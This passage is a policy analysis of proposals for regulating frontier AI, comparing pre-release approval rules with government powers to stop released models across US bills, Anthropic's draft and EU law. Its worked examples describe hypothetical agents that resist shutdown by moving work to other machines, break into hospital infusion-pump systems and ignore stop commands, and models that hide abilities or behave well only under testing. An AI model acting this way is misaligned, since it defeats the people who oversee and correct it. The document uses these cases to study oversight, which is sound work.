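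The Future of Life Institute, which published the Superintelligence Statement, made a similar proposal to Congress in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). The proposal cites the precautionary principle by name and puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to demonstrate a model's safety, security and "net public benefit" to get a licence. Net public benefit is a demanding requirement, since a harmless but useless model would fail it. The proposal is also ambiguous about when release would be prohibited. One passage would prohibit it unless the developer demonstrates that the model is suitable, while another would let independent auditors prohibit it if they identify a "significant unresolved risk". If the auditors find nothing wrong with a poorly understood model, the first wording would keep it off the market and the second might not.

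*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a later proposal from the same group, would require stronger evidence the more of three traits a system has: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with one trait would need a safety audit. For a system with two, the developer would have to submit an assessment that puts a numerical limit on the risk of major harm. A system with all three would need approval of a safety plan before training and, before deployment, a mathematical proof that it is controllable and will never resist being turned off. Authorities would have to approve the stronger systems "wherever the system can be used", so a model sold in fifty countries might need fifty approvals unless governments accepted each other's decisions.

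### How regulators approve drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Both groups point to industries where the developer already bears the burden of proof. In the United States, approval works roughly as follows.

| | New drug | New type of airliner | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant submits | Results of laboratory studies and human trials, manufacturing details, a proposed label | Design data, engineering analyses, results of ground and flight tests | A safety analysis of the design and site, emergency plans and, for new designs, an estimate of how often accidents would happen |
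| Who checks it | FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists, sometimes with outside advisers | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) engineers and pilots, and manufacturer's employees whom the FAA authorizes to act for it | Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff and an independent advisory committee |
| What standard it must meet | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh the risks in the labelled use | Detailed design rules; a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, by convention about one in a billion per flight hour | Reasonable assurance that the public has adequate protection; a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation |
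| What happens later | The FDA monitors side effects and can withdraw approval | The FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet | Inspectors work at the plant, and the commission can order a shutdown |

(The Future of Life Institute gives the nuclear limit as one meltdown in a million years. The figure of 1 in 10,000, which Wasil and colleagues cite, is the commission's usual benchmark for damage to the reactor core.)

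Thalidomide shows why the burden of proof matters. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, which was already popular in Europe as a sedative. The law gave the FDA 60 days to object, after which approval was automatic. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor reviewing the application, did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. She thought the company's evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe deformities in newborns, and the company withdrew its application the following spring. If Kelsey had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, it would have been on sale in American pharmacies for most of that time. Even so, some babies were harmed because the company had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials, which shows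 that a release to selected partners can be quite large.

Drugs are also politicians' favorite comparison. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, used it in spring 2026 to describe a planned executive order on AI. But as Görgen points out in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), the order was voluntary, and the draft gave the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than to a civilian regulator. By July, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was ruling out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

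The comparison fails mainly because a regulator can learn less from a trial of an AI model than from a trial of a drug. A drug is a fixed substance with a listed use, and a trial on 3,000 patients helps predict its effects on the next million because their bodies respond in similar ways. The flaw-finding model from our earlier example has no single listed use. One customer may use it to secure a hospital and the next to do the accounts, and a single malicious customer could cause a catastrophe that no trial with ordinary users would have revealed. Unlike drugs, some AI systems can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

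Aircraft engineers can reach one in a billion because they know how often parts fail. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A model has no parts with known failure rates, and two safeguards that rely on similar models may fail for the same reason. Aircraft designers also don't usually have to plan for an opponent, whereas people trying to jailbreak a model continually search for inputs that will get past its safeguards.

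The stakes in nuclear power are closer to those of advanced AI, and the regulator gets involved before construction, much as the Future of Life Institute wants regulators to get involved before training. But engineers know the main danger, which is that fuel overheats and releases radioactive material, and they can work through the ways it might happen. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. Unlike a model, a reactor also stays where its owner built it. A review of several years is tolerable for a plant that will run for sixty, but not for a model that its developer will replace within months.

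CFG's *We have no Science of safe AI*, a report from a European think tank, concludes that traditional safety standards don't fit AI because one model can operate in many high-stakes settings at once. It calls for standards based on what a model can do rather than on how it is used in a particular setting. So the older industries offer a good precedent for who should supply the evidence and who should check it, but an AI regulator can't use their standards of proof.

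### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. They pressed for a vote on it a year later, after the attack on Hugging Face. In their letter to congressional leaders, they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Although the bill would forbid some deployments and impose large fines, it is not an approval law.

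The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar House bill. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution. That makes the threshold hard to lower as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. The bill applies to developers as soon as they take steps to start a training run.

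The developer would have to "participate" in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over, on request, whatever materials the programme needs. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its design and training. This is about as much access as any examiner could want, but it means the department would hold everything a thief could want, and the bill has no specific rules on how the department must protect it.

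The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. It would run standardized and classified tests, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, to gather data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include a hostile government or terrorist group using a system as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding its abilities. They also include significant damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, which a red team will struggle to test for. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it covers any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions, such as a chatbot answering in French after its operator has told it to use English. This definition does little harm in a programme that collects data, but as a condition of release it would rule out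 every existing model.

S. 2938 requires a developer to let the government find out whether a model is controllable, but it does not require the model to be controllable. A developer may deploy a covered system if it is "in compliance with subsection (a)", which contains only the duties to participate and to hand over materials. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found and could recommend ways to contain them, but the developer would not have to adopt any of them. Even if the report showed that the model tried to escape in half the tests, the developer could lawfully publish the weights the next day.

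The department might argue that a developer who releases a model during testing has not really participated. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not explicitly require developers to wait for the results, so a court might have to decide. Even on the stricter reading, the developer would only have to finish the tests before release. The sponsors seem to have intended this. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, presents the bill as a transparency measure under which developers submit product information before they deploy.

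The fine for breaking either duty, or for deploying without having met them, is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. "Deploy" means giving access to the system to anyone outside the developer's custody, including vetted partners but not the developer's own staff. A developer in breach could therefore keep using a model internally without violating the ban on deployment, though the daily fine would still apply.

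The bill could lead to an approval law. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which makes that growth less certain than the review suggests.

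Two newer proposals go further. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would generally allow deployment only after the developer had carried out the NSA's recommendations. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. But the review looks only for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model without those abilities might pass even if it were impossible to switch off. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October does include loss of human control, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports. It calls for federal standards on that risk and independent audits before release, but it is an outline and does not specify how much a developer would have to prove.

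### An approval rule that covers control

A law that required controllability would have to specify who must apply, what they must prove, and what happens if they can't prove it. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model wants to offer it to the public as an agent that can search a customer's network on its own. The details of the developer's application for approval are invented.

The company trained the model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, so S. 2938 would not cover it. A better rule would use several thresholds, any one of which is enough, as the Future of Life Institute recommends. Under our rule, the company has to apply for approval before anyone outside it has access, because its model scored above the limit on a test of writing exploits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would start the process earlier. His proposal of 30 November, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic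 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, includes mandatory risk assessments before training and before internal use.

The law also needs a standard of proof. The company has to show that the risk of misuse is below a set limit and that its operators can control the model, even when it would otherwise act differently. AIGI (2025), an Oxford group that studies AI governance, recommends numerical estimates where good modelling is possible and systematic scenarios where estimates would be too uncertain. The regulator therefore asks for a numerical estimate of the risk of attacks on hospitals. For loss of control, it publishes twelve scenarios, such as the model copying its weights to a rented server, hiding its actions from the log, or moving its work elsewhere before a shutdown. The company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that its controls would stop each one. This legal standard lies between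 "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt".

The company presents its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that this model is acceptably safe for this use. Good behaviour in tests won't be enough, since the model may behave well only when it detects a test. *Affirmative safety* therefore calls for three other kinds of evidence, about the model's internal workings, about its training, and about the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. In one test of a developer's methods, testers train an unknown number of 100 models to follow instructions only when someone is watching. All 100 behave identically in the test, so the developer has to examine their internals to find the deceptive ones.

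Our company finds 31 of the 40 deceptive models and wrongly accuses six honest ones. This is an impressive research result but weak evidence that the company's own model is honest. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the study of model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The regulator focuses more on the controls that would work even if the model were dishonest. The company has limited what the agent can reach on a network, and in a drill its staff found and stopped every running copy within ten minutes.

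The examiner then tries to prove the company wrong. Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, while the Future of Life Institute would also accept accredited outside auditors. In our example, government scientists test for weapons-related abilities, and independent verifiers test the controls. The company pays a fee to the regulator, which chooses and pays the verifiers so that they have no reason to please the company. The verifiers run the shutdown scenario 500 times on what looks like an ordinary customer's network. In three runs, the agent has already moved its unfinished job to a second machine when the stop command arrives, and it keeps working there.

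The regulator has 60 days to decide and may take 60 more. It refuses general release because the company has not shown that it can reliably shut the agent down, but it approves a restricted version. If the regulator missed its deadline, the model would stay unreleased and the company could ask a court to order a decision. The American AI Security Act instead permits deployment if the government is late. That protects developers from an idle regulator, but it also lets a developer release a model without having proved anything if the examiners are too busy to decide in time. Congress abolished such automatic approval for drugs in 1962, after thalidomide.

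The company appeals to a panel of judges with technical advisers, arguing that three failures in 500 is a low rate and that nobody was harmed. The panel upholds the refusal because the regulator followed its published criteria and had reasonable grounds for its findings. It does not ask the regulator to prove that the model is dangerous, because that would reverse the burden of proof at the last step.

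Under the conditions of its approval, the company may serve 200 hospital security teams, and the agent may not start programs on other machines. The company must report any breach of these limits within 72 hours and may not publish the weights. The approval lasts a year, and any substantial modification needs a new application, except an urgent safety fix, which the company can make at once and justify afterwards. Without that exception, the rule would have the same fault as the Sanders–Casar pause.

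Four months later, a hospital discovers that the agent has got into a billing server outside its permitted area. The regulator suspends the approval the same day, and the company shuts off access and must show that it has fixed the fault before switching the agent back on. An application to publish a model's weights should meet the strictest standard, because the regulator could not suspend copies on other people's computers.

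### Objections to pre-release approval

Critics say that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and there is evidence to support their concern. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that methods for assessing the risk of general-purpose AI were too immature for good quantitative analysis. A developer can't prove that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 if nobody knows how to measure it. There is also a precedent in nuclear power. After 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not authorize construction of another new reactor until 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but it shows that an approval system can coexist with a long halt that no legislature voted for.

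Supporters can reply that if a developer fails because it has no evidence of safety, the rule is working. Nobody says the FDA has banned cures for Alzheimer's disease just because it hasn't approved one. This is a good reply when some system could plausibly meet the standard, but it is less convincing for the Future of Life Institute's top tier. The agents of 2026 are general, carry out long tasks with little supervision and match experts in many fields, so most would probably need a mathematical proof of controllability. Such proofs hardly exist for frontier models. The institute might not mind, since it holds that nobody knows how to control such systems and that more limited tools can provide almost all of the benefits. But then it should defend the result as a moratorium, including the drawbacks. A law with a more attainable standard, such as the twelve scenarios, would still have held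 back our company's agent, and the company would have known what to fix.

The regulator could also require less evidence for a release to 200 known customers than for a release to the general public. A developer could then earn some money and gather evidence while it worked towards wider approval. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can produce evidence that the most capable systems are under control.

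Approval could also become a formality. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking on its behalf, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful the company had made a new piece of flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. At NASA, engineers had seen hot gas eroding the seals on the space shuttle's boosters for years before the Challenger disaster of 1986, but managers kept approving flights because the shuttle had always returned safely. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned that a danger that had not yet caused a catastrophe might still cause one the next time, unless people completely understood it.

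Both organizations had demanding procedures and extensive documentation. A rule for AI can lower the risk of the same failure if examiners run their own tests, choose scenarios the developer hasn't seen and treat unexplained behaviour as a reason for refusal even when it has caused no harm. The regulator can also test its examiners by occasionally giving them a model with a known fault without telling them. S. 2938 provides for "blind model evaluations" but doesn't explain what they would involve. The bill otherwise illustrates what the critics fear, because a developer would satisfy it by taking part and handing over the files. Requiring approval at least lets the examiners' findings affect whether a model is released.

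The regulator also needs people who understand the models, and many of those people work for the developers. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, says in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told a Senate hearing in July that the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts at its national laboratories, according to *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, published by Sen. Maria Cantwell's office. Those experts can judge whether a model would help to make a weapon. They have less experience in judging whether an agent will resist being shut down, and the federal testing centre's $10 million a year won't hire many people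 with that experience. Application fees could pay for more staff. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, and critics have complained ever since that it is too eager to please them.

Companies can also influence a regulator by means other than money. Görgen recounts that in May 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks each spoke to President Trump shortly before he postponed the executive order on AI. The version Trump signed in June cut the government's access before release from 90 days to at most 30. It also gave AI companies significant influence over which models the testing would cover, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Anthropic has since drafted its own bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators directly as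 long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hawley objects to this kind of involvement on principle. "No to them writing the regulations," he said at a hearing in September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

Officials can abuse an approval system too. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* that the NSA director's discretion under the June order could let the government "weaponize" reviews against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The order's scheme was voluntary, and a mandatory one would give officials more power to punish some companies and favour others.

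Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make both kinds of abuse easier to expose. Current federal arrangements fall well short of this. In September the White House had still not published the testing framework it had finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even in a transparent approval system, legal safeguards would only partly protect a developer from an official who deliberately delays approval, because a court would find it hard to tell malice from a backlog. If developers could release models unless an official ordered a halt, the official would at least have to act publicly and give a reason.

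## The case for free release with a government power to stop it

Supporters of this position would let a developer release a frontier model without permission. The developer would have to test the model for catastrophic risks, publish the results and let outsiders check its work. The government could stop the model if it turned out to be seriously dangerous. The United States regulates cars roughly this way. A manufacturer certifies that a new car meets the safety standards and starts selling it, and the government can order a recall if the car has a dangerous defect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs when he called for binding rules in June 2026, according to Quartz. Cars are the closest match for what his company proposed, since aircraft and drugs need approval first.

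The main argument for this arrangement is that nobody yet knows how to examine a frontier model well enough to license it. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) calls the discipline "young", concedes that the world does not yet have a mature set of independent evaluators, and suggests that governments could start with lighter rules and revisit them later. Under an approval rule, every harmless model must wait while examiners run tests of doubtful value. If officials instead have a power to stop models, they delay only those they have some reason to fear, and the law can require them to put that reason in writing. In June, the government made Anthropic suspend two models without a statute written for such decisions. The Institute for Law & AI then concluded that federal legislation was urgently needed.

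### Duties by size in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed American version of this idea, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. (The copy on Trahan's website prints this as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure.) A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years:

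- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, at the latest when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, must also publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did, and report regularly on the risks of internal use.
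- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also retain an independent verifier that holds a licence from the department.

The auditor checks whether a developer has kept to its own plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan is good enough.

The Act covers only developers that meet both financial conditions, so a company that spent $20 billion building a superintelligence for its own use and had nothing to sell would need neither a safety framework nor a verifier. The department could also raise the thresholds but not lower them as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic's June framework partly avoids both problems. It starts at 10²⁵ operations, applies to companies with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, and raises the possibility of a threshold based on capabilities.

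The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways. It could give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and a thousand separate extortions of $2 million each might not count because each is far below the limit.

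A verifier has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike a risk tolerance, this standard sets no ceiling on risk. A model expected to save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine might pass even if it were also expected to cause 5,000 deaths a year through catastrophes. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, and developers can easily produce impressive forecasts of them.

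The verifier sees unredacted records and systems and reports at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time. If it recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has a week to say whether that is enough. The Act doesn't require the developer to make the corrections, but the department's regulations could. Developers choose their own verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. But the department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored.

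This system would take time to start. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable verifier received its licence. The power to stop a model has no such delay, so for the first year or two the commerce secretary might have to use it without any verifier's findings.

### From a verifier's finding to an emergency order

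The flaw-finding model from our earlier example took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. Suppose its developer, now very large, trains a successor with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company could publish its report and release the new agent on the same day, without needing anyone's approval.

Six weeks later, the company's verifier tests the agent on a copy of a hospital group's network. In 6 of 300 runs the agent breaks into the system that controls the patients' infusion pumps, and it carries on after the staff tell it to stop. On day 0, the verifier concludes that a single incident could kill more than 50 people, that the company's safeguards are inadequate and that the risk is imminent. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, and does so on day 2.

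The secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, without waiting for a technical assessment. Normally the company must first get notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing. Here the company gets two days and proposes a new filter, which the verifier defeats in an afternoon. On day 6 the secretary orders the company to stop offering the agent to hospitals and using it internally on any network connected to the outside. Customers in other industries keep their access, since an order can cover only part of a model's use.

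The order takes effect at once. Each day of violation can cost up to $10 million, and a person who wilfully violates the order can go to prison for up to ten years. The order also covers modified copies of the agent and, unless the secretary decides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the agent's outputs, so the company can't avoid it by making a slightly different version.

The company has ten days, until day 16, to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Act doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard is much easier to meet than the "clear and convincing evidence" in our approval example. The secretary may also appoint the hearing officer,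 so the company is in effect appealing to the department that issued the order.

If the company applies on the last day and the secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 46. The provisional order expires on day 51, 45 days after the company received it. The secretary therefore has five days to issue a final order, which requires a full written finding. If the decision comes earlier, the provisional order expires a week after it. The secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

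In our example the secretary issues a final order on day 48. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. The company can now challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Until this point, a court could have reviewed the order only on constitutional grounds. On day 100 the company shows that it has isolated the agent from medical devices and that the stop command works. The secretary has 14 days to respond and must lift the order if the company has met the conditions stated in it.

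The secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, which go only to the developer and to committees of Congress. A company could therefore spend six weeks under an order without the public knowing. The Act would also limit the government, because federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's procedure. An official who cited a lesser danger to national security could apparently still use other laws.

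### Anthropic's draft and the federal judge

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico had obtained. The draft uses the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Business Today, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent and come from a cyberattack, the creation of biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list is longer and includes help with nuclear and chemical weapons. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have the same 72 hours to report it.

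The largest difference is who can stop the model. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. In our example, the agent would stay in hospitals after day 6 unless the department had persuaded the judge by then. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be short. But the department would have to convince the judge of the danger, whereas a judge reviewing the secretary's order under the FRONTIER Act needs to be convinced only that the secretary acted reasonably. The draft is private, and published accounts don't give the standard of proof.

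| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden of proof | The commerce secretary, at a hearing held after a provisional order has taken effect | The Commerce Department, before a judge suspends the model |
| What happens if the danger is plausible but unproven | A provisional order may stop the model for up to 45 days; without a full finding, it can then return | The model stays in use unless the department persuades the judge |

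In both cases the developer must supply information but does not have to prove that its model is safe. The 45 days give the government time to investigate while the model is off the market. That is not long enough to settle a disagreement about whether a system would escape human control, since researchers have been arguing about that for years.

The draft is narrower than Anthropic's own framework of four months earlier, which listed automated research and development as a fourth category of risk because AI systems that speed up research could amplify the others. The framework also offered governments a range of options for blocking models. Under one, an agency could prohibit further deployments if an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without proof that the harm was imminent. Another would allow temporary emergency remedies that would end after a set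 period unless a court upheld them. The draft makes going to a judge compulsory, which the framework had suggested as one of the safeguards against overreach.

In AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, reporters considered the harm thresholds high and noted that a company the law would regulate wrote the draft. The objection about thresholds also applies to the House bill, which uses the same numbers.

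The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* describes this as contradicting the company's statement in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". Overriding state laws doesn't in itself contradict that statement, because Anthropic had said Congress could do so if it passed federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. But the draft, as reported, doesn't seem to meet that condition.

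### The European rule and the Commission's powers

In the European Union, developers must assess the danger before release but don't need government approval. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model, including with simulated attacks, and must also assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

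The EU's Code of Practice adds a rule for deciding whether to proceed. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way to show compliance with the Act, and most leading American developers have signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk, compare each systemic risk with them, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk or hold the model back. Around the time of release, the signatory sends the Commission a report explaining its reasoning, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

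A European developer of the hospital agent would therefore have had to judge the risk acceptable before selling the agent. This is a stricter duty than publishing an assessment, but a company with a large investment to recover is not an impartial judge of its own model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, so it could act on weaker evidence than the American commerce secretary would need, though it might not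 be willing to withdraw a popular American model.

### The release bars in California and New York

Two American states came close to forbidding the release of unreasonably dangerous models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing an official's approval before release, and the state's attorney general could have sued the developer for judging wrongly.

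Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. The following year he signed SB 53, the state's current disclosure law, which doesn't bar any release.

New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no such prohibition.

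The FRONTIER Act wouldn't replace these bars. A developer that follows its own safety framework and reports honestly can release a model it has good reason to think dangerous without breaking any explicit rule in the Act, unless the secretary has issued an order. An "unreasonable risk" rule would make the developer consider the threat of a lawsuit before release, when it knows more about the model than anyone else. But the developer would have to guess what a court would later consider unreasonable, and a cautious one might withhold safe models.

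States might still be able to try again. The House bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The auditing clause explicitly includes any requirement to obtain approval before release, so a state could not set up its own version of the FDA. A simple prohibition like the one in SB 1047 seems to fall outside all three areas, though developers would surely dispute this. The bill as introduced sets no time limit on its restriction of state laws. An earlier discussion draft from the same sponsors limited the restriction to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

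### Whether "imminent" comes too late

Critics argue that under the FRONTIER Act, officials would learn about many dangers but could act on very few of them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, observes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident need not involve any harm. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, a model deceiving the developer to get around controls, or a loss of control over a model. In the essay's reading, even an escape from a test environment would count. Yet the secretary could stop the model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

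The flaw-finding model shows how much depends on that word. With its weights published, the invented chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 50 per year. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a catastrophe during the 45 days of a provisional order is only about 1 in 400, but over ten years it is nearly 1 in 5. An official who has to show that disaster is about to strike could never stop this model, although few people would knowingly accept such odds.

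Loss of control may be harder still to stop in time. A system that hides its abilities may give no sign of danger until it acts, and by then it may have copied itself to computers that its developer can't reach. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading AI companies have recently reported has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Critics can answer that a government should act now, because it can only prevent a catastrophe before one happens.

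The bill's definitions give its supporters a fairly good reply. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the harm is not imminent. A 1 in 50 chance per year exists from the day the developer publishes the weights, so the secretary could stop the model at once. But "imminent" usually means that something is about to happen, and a court might hesitate to treat the word as adding nothing. The literal reading would also justify an emergency order for nearly every risk that a verifier considered unacceptable, which may be more power than the sponsors intended. Congress could settle the question by stating a probability and a period of time.

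Supporters can also say that emergency orders are meant for emergencies. Verifiers would deal with slower dangers through their regular reports, and the department could require an extra assessment at any time, such as after an incident. An order can cover training and internal use, so the secretary would not have to wait for release. A broader power would also be easier to abuse, which is a worry about pre-release approval too.

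This reply is persuasive for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because a late order can still prevent most of the harm. It is much weaker for open weights. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification that requires a new report, but the developer may publish the report and the weights together. An order issued the next day would come too late for copies that others had already downloaded. Supporters could fix this and keep their general position by requiring a month's notice before a developer publishes weights and letting the secretary delay publication on weaker evidence.

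### Congress after the November elections

None of these proposals had become federal law by early December 2026. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill lapses in January, as do the Sanders–Casar bills.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had been negotiating their own bill on catastrophic risks. Their group considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would have moved part of the burden of proof to developers without requiring them to get approval. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled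 by late September. Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Opponents also blocked a bill that would have given the government access to a model for 45 days before its release, 50% longer than the voluntary limit in the June executive order.

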